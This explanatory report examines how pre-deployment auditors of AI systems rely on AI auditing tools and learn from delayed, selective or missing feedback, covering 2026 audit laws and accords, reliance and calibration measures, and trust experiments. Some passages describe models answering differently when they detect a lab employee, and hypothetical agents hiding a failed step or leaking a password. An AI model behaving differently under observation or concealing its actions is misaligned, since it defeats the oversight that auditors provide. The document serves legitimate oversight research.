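# How human auditors rely on AI output when checking AI systems before release, and what feedback their judgements get

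## Who checks AI systems before release, and what reliance and calibration mean

Pre-deployment review is the assessment of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that informs the decision to release it. Auditors, who may work inside or outside the company that built the system, judge whether it could help someone make a weapon, break into computer networks, deceive its users or escape its operators' control. Nobody can yet reliably detect such tendencies from the numbers inside a model. Auditors therefore work largely from written records of what the system said and did in tests, and from what other AI systems wrote about those tests. The quality of a review depends on whether auditors can tell sound AI output from faulty output. Their ability to improve depends partly on finding out which of their judgements were wrong.

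### Who the auditors are

Developers' own staff do much of the testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a model's maker is often also its main assessor. Outside organisations also check models. METR, a research nonprofit in California, measures how long and difficult a task AI agents can complete on their own and reviews developers' written risk assessments. Apollo Research, based in London, looks for signs that a model deceives its developers or pursues goals they did not give it. Governments employ evaluators too, most prominently at the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In June 2026 a US executive order asked companies to voluntarily share new models with the government for up to 30 days before wider release, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the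 administration’s stance*.

The journalist Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that these groups share no standard for what a rigorous audit involves. Auditors' access is also unsettled. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with about the same access as the company's own risk teams and a right to publish. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, agrees that auditors need access to people. He argues that giving an auditor a million documents is no more useful than giving them none. But he also expects auditors who share an office with the staff to become their friends, and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

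### From test runs to a release decision

Suppose a developer wants to release a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision. The company's safety framework, its published rules for handling severe risks, requires extra safeguards if the agent has a certain capability, such as carrying out a cyberattack unaided. Staff test the agent on 5,000 tasks. Each run produces a transcript, the full record of the agent's messages, reasoning and actions, which can run to hundreds of pages. An AI auditing tool reads all 5,000 transcripts and flags 200. Staff read the flagged transcripts and a few dozen others chosen at random.

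Meanwhile an outside evaluator gets access for a few weeks, runs its own tests and comments on the developer's draft risk report. Senior managers read that report or a summary, then release the agent, release it with added safeguards, or hold it back. The auditor's judgement is one of several inputs to their decision, and the added safeguards may change the system the auditor judged.

Laws are beginning to require parts of this sequence. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework. The framework must describe how they set capability thresholds, use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and review those assessments before deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. Covering in-house use matters because a company's own engineers may work with a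 model well before the public does. By the time a developer deploys a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

### The accord and the new state laws

Demand for outside auditors grew quickly in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Business Standard describes four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator who also checks them, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the internal team and the external auditor or evaluator.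 The accord does not specify a common auditor or a single testing method.

The deadlines came later, in a White House statement of 3 December quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). According to the statement, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist.

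An Act of the Illinois General Assembly requires large developers to have an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and must assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

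California passed two laws in September 2026. The first gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI models (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the law the first framework of its kind in the country (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The second sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from selling or conducting the audits it covers from then on (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Virginia has so far only ordered a study of licensing, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party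 audits*.

Much of this auditing checks procedures. The yearly Illinois audit does not have to coincide with a release, so an auditor could truthfully find full compliance at a developer whose next model has a serious fault. California may come closer to pre-deployment review. An earlier version of SB 813, analysed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, allowed a covered audit to be either a check of compliance with state law or an assessment of a model against an "advanced safety standard". The Illinois audit provisions also do not require anyone to tell auditors how the models they examined later performed, and incident reports go to state officials.

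### Three kinds of model output

An auditor meets AI output from the system under audit, from auditing tools and from the developer's own paperwork. The reasons for doubt differ.

Auditors can draw on a system's behaviour and its self-reports. If an agent deletes a file during a test, the deletion is a fact, but the agent might not do the same in ordinary use. If it then writes that it deleted the file to save space, that explanation may be false. Krywko describes an experiment relevant to both problems, which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported in August 2026. Its researchers varied the identity of the user presented to a model and kept the underlying tasks the same. The effects were small on average, but when the user was presented as an AI lab employee, the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning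 that they recognised the user. Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, says newer models no longer do this, which makes the shift harder to spot. Chiodo concludes that auditors must find ways to sample a model's behaviour when nothing signals a test. Steinhardt doubts that having people read random real-world interactions is enough, because it does not let them anticipate new problems.

Auditing tools propose tests, search transcripts, grade answers and draft reports. They can raise false alarms or miss problems, and a tool built on a model closely related to the system under audit may miss the errors that system makes. People also tend to follow an automated aid's errors and overlook what it does not flag, a tendency called automation bias.

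Developer evidence is the least obvious of the three. A risk report is a company document with people's names on it, but an AI system may have written the test code, graded the answers behind the headline score and drafted the paragraph that interprets that score. An outside auditor who wants to treat AI output with caution may not know which passages rely on it.

### Reliance

Reliance is how far a person's judgement moves towards an AI system's output. An auditor who puts the chance of a serious fault at 20%, sees a tool's estimate of 80% and settles on 50% has moved halfway towards it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes reliance from trust, which is an attitude. Reliance is behaviour that others can observe. Someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, as an auditor with 5,000 transcripts to check in one week probably must.

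For yes-or-no judgements, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues. The scheme classifies each case by whether the person's first judgement was right, whether the AI's advice was right, and whether the person then changed their mind. It gives four outcomes when applied to an auditor and an auditing tool.

| First judgement | Tool's output | Auditor keeps the first judgement | Auditor switches |
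|---|---|---|---|
| Right: the agent deleted a log to hide a failed step | Wrong: the tool labels the deletion routine clean-up | Correct self-reliance: the concealment goes into the report | Over-reliance: the auditor drops a true finding |
| Wrong: the auditor passes a long transcript as clean | Right: the tool flags a step where the agent sent a password to an outside site | Under-reliance: the auditor dismisses the flag as a false alarm | Correct AI reliance: the auditor rereads the step and reports the leak |

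Two ratios summarise the table. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the AI's advice when their first judgement was wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first judgement when it was right and the advice is wrong. Both would ideally equal 1. Suppose an auditor and a tool disagree on 40 of 1,000 transcripts. The tool is right on 25 of them and the auditor switches on 20 of those, so relative AI reliance is 0.8. The auditor was right on the other 15 but keeps their judgement on only 6, so relative self-reliance is 0.4. Together, the ratios suggest that this auditor generally defers to the tool, switching most of the time whoever is right, which the 0.8 alone would not show.

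The remaining 960 transcripts cannot be used to measure reliance. As von Felten and colleagues explain, when a person's first judgement matches the AI's advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or reached the same answer alone. This is a large gap for auditing, because most transcripts are probably harmless, so the auditor and the tool will usually agree. These cases of agreement include transcripts that both wrongly pass as clean. Such errors fall outside the four cells, but they count as over-reliance under Raees and Papangelis's broader definition, which is accepting incorrect AI advice.

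The scheme also requires people to make a first judgement before they see the advice. Experimenters can arrange this, and did in 20 of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis. In real reviews, auditors often see the flag first, because the tool is meant to spare them the reading. The records then lack the first judgement needed to fill in the table. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies, so this literature also gives little direct evidence about experienced auditors.

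How readily an auditor should accept a flag depends on the base rate, the share of transcripts that contain the fault. Von Felten and colleagues give the example of a breast cancer screening test that catches 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, in a group where 1% have the disease. An auditing tool with the same accuracy, checking 10,000 transcripts of which 1% are faulty, would flag 80 of the 100 faulty transcripts and 990 of the 9,900 sound ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. An auditor who rejects most of the flags is behaving sensibly, but risks rejecting the 80 correct ones too.

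### Calibration and discrimination

Reliance concerns the response to a single piece of output. Calibration and discrimination describe an auditor's record over many judgements. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the judgement proves right: of all the systems an auditor rates as 20% likely to be faulty, about 20% should turn out faulty. Discrimination is the ability to give faulty systems higher risk ratings than sound ones. (Researchers on human-AI decisions, von Felten and colleagues among them, also write of "calibrating" reliance to an AI's accuracy, which is a different idea.)

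In a hypothetical example, three auditors rate the risk of each of ten systems, two of which are faulty. The developer holds back any system with a rating above 30%.

| Auditor | Two faulty systems | Eight sound systems | Calibrated? | Discriminates? | Systems held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% each | 20% each | Yes | Not at all | None |
| B | 60% each | 40% each | No | Perfectly | All ten |
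| C | 50% each | 50% for two, 0% for six | Yes | Mostly | Four, including both faulty ones |

Auditor A knows how common faults are but not which systems have them. Auditor B rates every faulty system above every sound one, but the percentages are wrong, since all the systems rated 60% were faulty and none of those rated 40% were. A standard measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty system has a higher rating than a randomly chosen sound one, counting a tie as half. It is 50% for A, which is chance, 100% for B and 87.5% for C. Scoring formulas such as the Brier score combine calibration and discrimination in one number.

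The two weaknesses need different remedies. Someone who knew the outcomes could correct B's ratings with a conversion table, in which 60% means the system is almost certainly faulty and 40% means it is almost certainly sound. A conversion table would not help A, who has to learn what distinguishes faulty systems from sound ones. To learn that, an auditor needs to see examples of both and be told which is which.

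### Kinds of feedback

Outcome feedback means learning what really happened after a judgement. It is immediate when an auditor reads a seeded case, a test item with a known answer, and sees the answer minutes later. If a fault surfaces in, say, the eighth month of public use, the feedback is delayed, and the auditor may have since reviewed several other systems and forgotten which cue decided their judgement.

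Feedback is sparse when auditors learn the outcomes of only a few of their judgements, whatever the reason. Selective feedback is more troublesome because the decision itself determines which outcomes anyone sees. If a developer releases only the systems that its auditors rate as safe, users may discover that one of them is harmful, but nobody will discover that a shelved system would have been harmless. Selection also happens within a single review. Staff who reread only the flagged transcripts will find the tool's false alarms but almost none of its misses. Feedback on a single judgement can easily be both delayed and selective.

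Sometimes auditors get no feedback at all, because a fault may appear only in rare circumstances or do harm that nobody traces back to the model. The Transparency Coalition, which follows state AI legislation, compares AI auditors to accounting firms and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed because it had signed off on Enron's books. Enron failed publicly, and people could trace the failure directly to its accounts. But an AI auditor who hears nothing after a release cannot tell whether the system was sound, the safeguards caught the fault, or the fault has yet to appear.

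## What theory says an auditor can learn from late, rare or missing outcomes

Auditors can learn how common faults are and how often an auditing tool errs only from past cases where someone found out the truth. Missing outcomes therefore weaken a review from the first flag, regardless of whether auditors improve with experience.

### What one flag is worth

The calculation needs the base rate and two facts about the tool. Its sensitivity is the share of faulty transcripts that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of sound transcripts that it flags. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest in odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

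posterior odds = prior odds × (sensitivity ÷ false-positive rate)

Suppose 2% of transcripts contain a fault, and the tool flags 80% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. The prior odds of a fault are 2 to 98, or about 0.02. A flag multiplies these odds by 8 (80% divided by 10%), which raises them to about 0.16, a probability of about 14%. If the tool raises no flag, the multiplier is 20% divided by 90%, and the probability falls from 2% to just under 0.5%.

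The chance that a flagged transcript is faulty depends heavily on the base rate. If 0.5% of transcripts are faulty, a flag from the tool means a 4% chance of a fault, but if 10% are faulty, the same flag means a 47% chance. An auditor who has seen few confirmed faults has little basis for choosing between these figures, so they cannot tell whether dismissing the flag is sensible or under-reliance on the tool.

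A second flag of the same quality, from an independent tool, multiplies the odds by 8 again, to about 1.3, which is a probability of about 57%. The tools are independent only if, among faulty transcripts, the second is no more likely to flag those that the first flagged, and the same holds among sound ones. If the second tool merely copies the first, it would repeat the flag whether or not the fault was real, so the multiplier is 1 and the probability stays at 14%. Many real pairs of tools probably fall between these two cases. If a second tool repeats 90% of the first one's correct flags and 60% of its false alarms, the multiplier is 1.5 and the probability rises only to about 20%.

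Auditors may find it hard to tell which case they are in. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, points out that adding contributors to a decision need not make it draw on more independent views, because different AI systems may reuse the same data or inherit the same framing. He also describes how caveats and dependencies drop out as an analysis passes from one summary to the next. If a flag is repeated in a draft risk report and then in a briefing, a reader may well count it three times.

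According to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), an auditor without human-checked cases can use three AI judges to estimate how often an agent succeeds, but only if the judges' errors are independent of one another given whether the agent actually succeeded. This independence is hard to confirm without checked cases.

More material can also raise confidence without raising accuracy. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* recounts a 1965 experiment in which Stuart Oskamp gave people a case study in instalments. The gap between their estimated and actual accuracy widened as they read more.

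### Scoring a run of judgements

One flag tests one judgement. To score many, forecasters often use the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of a fault and y is 1 if the system proved faulty and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect. The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, one groups the judgements by stated probability. Reliability is the average squared gap between the probability stated for each group and the share of that group that proved faulty. Despite its name, it measures miscalibration, so a low figure is good. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of faulty systems and the overall share. It is closely related to discrimination, so a high figure is good. Uncertainty is the overall share of faulty systems multiplied by the share of sound ones, and is the same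 for every auditor who judges the same systems.

The three hypothetical auditors introduced earlier, who each rated ten systems of which two were faulty, score as follows.

| Auditor | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (20% for every system) | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| B (60% for the faulty two, 40% for the rest) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| C (50% for four systems, 0% for six) | 0 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

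A and B have the same score for opposite reasons. Once the outcomes are known, B can reach a perfect score by relabelling the two ratings, while A still has to find out what sets faulty systems apart.

Feedback therefore improves reliability most readily. It can improve resolution only if it is presented with the evidence and that evidence contains usable cues, and it cannot change uncertainty. Experiments on forecasting fit this pattern. In *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices* (1995), calibration improved in every group that received feedback, but forecasters' skill improved only when outcomes were presented in the format of the task, not with simple outcome feedback. Benson and Önkal, in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and found that showing them their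 own calibration record improved their calibration. In Stone and Opel (2000), *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, feedback on performance also reduced overconfidence.

Few auditors will have a record of 220 scored judgements, and short records distort the split. *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* shows that the usual calculation overestimates the reliability term and that no unbiased version exists. Suppose an auditor gives each of five systems a 20% chance of failing, and is exactly right. The chance that exactly one of the five fails is only 41%, so in the other 59% of cases the auditor gets a penalty for miscalibration.

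### Faults that never come to light

Everything so far assumes that outcomes, once they arrive, are correct. Suppose instead that only 40% of faults ever come to light. An auditor clears 20 systems, each with 95% confidence that it is sound, and so expects one to fail. If 15% of such systems are in fact faulty, three of the 20 are, but the expected number of visible failures is 20 × 0.15 × 0.40, or 1.2. The auditor therefore looks well calibrated, even though the true error rate is three times the stated one.

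The auditor's record of one failure is very weak evidence of good calibration. An auditor whose 95% confidence is accurate, and whose every error surfaces, would see exactly one failure 38% of the time. The overconfident auditor with hidden faults would see exactly one 37% of the time. By the odds rule, observing one failure therefore multiplies the odds in favour of good calibration by only about 1.02. If every fault surfaced, the overconfident auditor would see exactly one failure only 14% of the time, and three or more 60% of the time, so observing one failure would be much stronger evidence of good calibration.

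The rate of visible failures is the fault rate multiplied by the discovery rate, so an auditor can't work out either one from visible failures alone. If 6% of released systems visibly fail, it could be that 6% are faulty and users find every fault, that 15% are faulty and users find 40% of the faults, or that 30% are faulty and users find 20%. To separate the two rates, somebody must estimate the discovery rate another way, perhaps by examining a few released systems far more thoroughly than ordinary users do.

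An auditor who knew that only 40% of faults surface could correct for this by expecting 0.4 visible failures in 20 systems instead of one. But 20 systems would still be too few to judge by, because even an auditor whose 95% confidence was justified would see at least one failure about a third of the time. Telling the two auditors apart reliably would take well over a hundred cleared systems.

### Systems that auditors block

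The 20 systems in the example all reached the public. If a developer instead shelves a system on an auditor's advice, nobody finds out whether blocking it was right. Statisticians call this form of selective feedback the selective-labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) traces the term to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, whose main example was bail. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have missed the court date or committed another crime (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025).

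D'Amour encountered the problem as a graduate student, while advising a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. If the software rejected a loan that the loan officers had made, he could check its decision against the repayment records. If it approved a loan that the officers had refused, he had no repayment records to check. The same would hold for an auditing tool compared with human auditors. The record can show whether the tool was right to object to a system that people released, but not whether it was right to pass a system that people blocked.

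Outcomes from released systems show an auditor the probability of a fault given both the evidence and the decision to release. The auditor wants the probability given the evidence alone. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) draws this distinction for machine learning. The two probabilities can differ widely, especially if the people who decided on release relied on impressions they never wrote down.

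D'Amour, explaining a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, shows that the data can still establish a range for the number of faulty systems a tool would release. Suppose auditors block 30 of 100 systems and the tool would have released 10 of those 30. Anywhere from none to all of those 10 might be faulty, so the number of faulty systems the tool would release is uncertain by 10. More data of the same kind would not settle what proportion of them are faulty.

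A randomised comparison of two human-run processes does better. For example, two groups of auditors, one with a tool and one without, might each judge 100 randomly assigned systems and block 20. Six of the systems released without the tool later prove faulty, compared with three of those released with it. Because random assignment gives both groups roughly the same number of faulty systems, the group with the tool must have blocked about three more faulty systems and three fewer sound ones. Auditors can learn this without releasing any blocked systems. However, the method works only if faults in released systems surface, and a developer is unlikely to have 200 comparable releases to randomise.

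Other methods use disagreement or agreement among decision-makers to make up for missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) relies on differences in leniency, since lenient decision-makers approve some cases that stricter colleagues would have rejected, and the outcomes of those cases can then be observed. That suits courts and banks, where many officials handle similar cases, better than a release decision that one company makes once for each model. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* treats the experts' verdict as the true answer in cases they consistently reject. This is reasonable when the experts are good, but for auditors it assumes the accuracy that is in question.

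### Fixes and short-lived models

Fixing a problem that an auditor correctly identified can also remove the evidence that the auditor was right. For example, an auditor reports that an agent leaks passwords, the developer retrains it, and the released version leaks none. The result would look the same if the finding were a false alarm and the agent would never have leaked a password in ordinary use. To distinguish the two cases, the developer would have to keep testing the original version, which costs money and does nothing for the next release. The absence of leaks also does not show that the fix was complete, because retraining may have removed the behaviour in the situations that the auditor tried and left it in others.

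Delay matters more because developers keep replacing their models. Suppose that a fault takes a year on average to surface, with the same chance of discovery each month, and that the developer replaces each model after six months. Only about 39% of faults would surface while the model was in service, so the 40% in the earlier example could occur without concealment or carelessness. If the auditor reviews the next model three months after the last release, only 22% of the last model's faults will have surfaced. The auditor therefore has to apply the same rule again before learning how well it worked. By the time the auditor finds out, the company has withdrawn the model, and the auditor must guess how much of the lesson applies to later ones.

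### Why confidence survives poor judgement

Auditors in this position often become confident in their judgements, and *Confidence in Judgment* (1978), by the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth, explains why. Clinicians and other experts had great confidence in judgements that studies found to be poor. To explain this, Einhorn and Hogarth modelled tasks in which a person judges a case, acts on the judgement, and later uses the outcome to assess it.

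Summarising their earlier work in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) describe how the structure of such tasks makes it hard to learn from outcomes. People rarely see what would have happened to the cases they rejected, such as job applicants they turned away. Good outcomes among the cases they accepted can come from a favourable base rate, from accepting only a few cases, or from the effects of acceptance itself. In their formal model, overconfidence in poor judgement can arise and persist under a wide range of these conditions.

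An auditor with no skill can appear to be right almost every time. In an invented example, 10 of 100 systems are faulty, and an auditor clears 50 of the 100 by tossing a coin. Five of the cleared systems are faulty. Safeguards that the developer adds before release neutralise three of those five faults, and one of the remaining two never comes to light. The auditor therefore sees 49 of the 50 clearances turn out well.

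Einhorn and Hogarth add that people tend to remember outcomes as counts, and that turning a count into a rate means also attending to the occasions when nothing happened. An auditor may vividly recall four dangerous behaviours found before release but have no idea how many there were to find.

In their example, a waiter believes he can tell which customers will tip well, gives them better service, and collects better tips from them. To learn whether he can really tell, he would have to serve some promising customers badly and some unpromising ones well, and risk losing money. To run the same experiment on release decisions, an auditor would have to approve systems that looked dangerous, which no responsible developer would allow. An auditor can easily run it within a review by closely reading some transcripts that look clean.

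The model shows that confidence can persist without skill, but not how often this happens, and nobody has fitted it to AI auditors. It does give a reason to discount an auditor's long record of uneventful releases, because that record is close to what the model predicts for someone who cannot tell safe systems from unsafe ones.

### Kind and wicked environments

Hogarth later called settings where experience misleads "wicked" learning environments. Feedback in them is poor, misleading or missing, whereas in "kind" environments it is plentiful, accurate and tied to the judgement it concerns. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) describes an early twentieth-century physician in New York who was famous for spotting typhoid before other doctors could. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, and his predictions kept coming true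 because his hands were spreading the disease.

Hogarth and colleagues compare the cases from which a person learns with the cases to which the person then applies the lesson. An environment is kind when the two match, allowing for random error, and wicked when they differ systematically. Their categories cover most of the difficulties described so far:

- Some cases are missing from the learning set. Blocked systems and undiscovered faults are of this kind.
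- The population has changed without the learner noticing. An auditor who learned from older models to look for written remarks about being tested may take their absence in newer models as reassuring.
- Action has altered the outcomes, as when a developer repairs the faults that an auditor reports.
- The cue has no connection with what the learner wants to predict. Hogarth and colleagues give the example of hiring people on their looks, and an auditor who trusts a risk report because it reads well may be making a similar mistake.

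A larger sample reduces random error, but it may do nothing to reduce a systematic mismatch between the cases an auditor sees and all the cases that occur. If releases with no reported problems all have the same hidden faults, an auditor learns no more about those faults from a thousand of them than from 20. It is also unclear how people who know that cases are missing should correct for them, and they mostly treat the cases they have seen as representative.

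The same paper describes a "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid an option after a bad experience and so never collect the evidence that would change their minds. An auditor who wasted a week on false alarms from one tool may stop checking its flags. If the developer then improves the tool, the auditor will not find out, and will rely on it too little for as long as they ignore its flags.

People can also build a kind environment on purpose. Hogarth and Soyer let people experience the outcomes of simulated random processes one after another, and the participants' answers became quite accurate on problems that people usually get wrong. A changing environment can be kind too if the change follows a pattern, as the seasons do. It is an important open question whether successive AI models change in a way that auditors can learn to anticipate.

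### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing where intuitive judgement fails, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other experts whose intuition works. After several years of examining their differences, they reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they mostly agreed. They describe skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue calls up something stored in memory. It can develop only if the environment contains valid cues and the person has a proper chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

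A building about to collapse in a fire probably shows early signs, and a commander who attends many fires can learn them. The public has no such signs of a share's future price, so a trader's hunch deserves less trust, however experienced the trader is. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether a hunch can be trusted, because hunches that come from skill feel the same to the expert as those that come from a crude rule of thumb. People become especially confident when evidence is flimsy but repetitive, which is another reason to worry about AI reports that copy one another.

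Even good feedback may not make people less confident in their judgements. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training. Statistics from the training school showed that his unit's predictions were almost worthless, but he still felt he could tell how each new candidate would do.

Pre-deployment review is a bundle of tasks, and they meet the two conditions to very different degrees.

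| Judgement | When the auditor can learn the answer | How clear the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Does the attack code that the agent wrote really work? | Within minutes, by running it in a closed environment | Clear |
| Did the auditing tool misread this transcript? | Within hours, if another person reads it | Fairly clear, though both readers may miss the same thing |
| Would the agent behave the same way outside a test? | After months, if at all | Often disputed |
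| Is the system safe enough to release? | After months or years, and only if the developer releases it | Rarely clear |

The last two rows fail the feedback condition outright. They may also fail the valid-cues condition, but nobody can yet tell, because finding out whether an environment has valid cues requires outcomes. Philip Tetlock collected experts' long-range political forecasts for years before it became clear that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. No comparable set of outcomes exists for release decisions.

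Even when outcomes are known promptly, they may not show whether an auditor was right. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, warn that the truth about a deployed AI system may emerge late or never, and they describe a dispute that plenty of data did not settle. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. Its developer replied that the scores were equally well calibrated across groups. Each side used a different definition of fairness. Vadlamani and colleagues note that safety has even less of an agreed definition, so two auditors could watch the same released model for a year and still disagree about who had been right.

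A bad outcome also does not prove a bad decision. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) makes the general argument that outcomes depend on luck as well as judgement. If an auditor puts the risk of a serious failure at 5% and the failure happens, that alone does not show the estimate was wrong. Only a series of such cases can show an error, and few auditors will ever see enough of them.

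Kahneman and Klein note that simple algorithms often beat people where cues are weak, mainly because an algorithm applies the cues consistently. But building an algorithm to make the release decision requires a measurable outcome, a stock of similar cases and conditions that will not soon change, and the auditor lacks these.

### The reply from intermediate checks

One objection is that auditors do not wait for real-world outcomes to check their judgements. They reproduce a failure, ask a colleague to read the same transcript, or rerun the test with a different prompt. These checks take minutes or days, and their results are often clear. By Kahneman and Klein's account, someone who performs hundreds of them should acquire real skill. Theories of intuition also apply less strongly to a person who can stop, write out the argument and test each step.

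This reply is largely right about the upper rows of the table. It is weaker for the lower rows, because most quick checks start from something somebody has already noticed and so reveal little about unsuspected faults. Auditors may also dismiss a correct flag as a false alarm when they can't reproduce the fault. If a fault appears in one run out of 20, ten repeat runs will miss it 60% of the time.

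Reading transcripts at random can find faults that nobody suspected. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends audits in which people check episodes chosen at random with known probabilities, because the estimate is then valid however badly the AI judges perform. In the earlier example of 5,000 transcripts, of which a tool flagged 200, staff might read 48 of the 4,800 unflagged ones. Each fault they found would represent about 100 that the tool had missed. If they found none, the tool could still have missed nearly 300. The method assumes that the human readers recognise a fault when they see one. Seeded cases can test that assumption, though measuring a low miss rate requires many of them.

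Quick feedback also has to measure the right thing. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) distinguishes between having a safety benchmark and having proof that its results are informative about deployment. It cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which disputed definitions, reused data and minimal statistical testing were the norm. An auditor who gets prompt feedback from a weak benchmark will become good at predicting its results, but not necessarily at predicting how a system behaves in deployment.

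Kahneman and Klein agree that expertise is usually patchy. Financial auditors, for instance, may be skilled with hard figures such as money owed by customers but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. The two differ in emphasis. Kahneman stresses how readily professionals carry confidence from tasks they have mastered to tasks they have not, while the experts Klein describes seem less prone to this. Engineers and weather forecasters, who get clear feedback and suffer for their errors, tend to refuse questions outside their competence. When a manager asks whether an AI system is safe to release, an auditor who has reproduced 200 failures could answer with unwarranted confidence or decline to answer.

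## Experiments on trust in AI advice with and without feedback

If people learn from outcomes how far to trust a source, those who never see the outcomes should follow a bad advisor about as readily as a good one. Testing this requires giving the correct answers to some participants and not others, which researchers have rarely done. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies in which people worked with AI. Only 10 told any participants the correct answers, and none chose at random who received them. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, which leaves little room for learning.

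### Advisors that were always right or never right

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, running four experiments and registering their hypotheses before analysing any data. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. They also rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard enough that students in the first two experiments got 49% right, no better than guessing.

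Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and gave a revised answer after each conversation. In the first three experiments the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was true. On the first four questions it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers measured reliance as the share of participants who switched to its answer on the fifth question.

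| Experiment and condition | People | Advisor right on all four earlier questions | Right on two | Right on none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: conversation, feedback | 123 | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: conversation, no feedback | 128 | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: conversation, feedback | 106 | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: conversation, no feedback | 97 | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint, feedback | 103 | 25% | – | 6% |
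| 3: one-line hint, no feedback | 114 | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: conversation with AI, feedback | 140 | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: conversation with a person, feedback | 123 | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first two experiments, the last question was one the participant felt unsure about. People who saw the correct answer after each conversation followed the always-right advisor more than the never-right one. People who didn't see the correct answers followed all three advisors about 90% of the time. The two experiments were run at different times with different students, so Jones and colleagues repeated the comparison in a third, randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not. They also made persuasion harder by having the advisor always argue for the wrong answer on the last question, which was now the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average).

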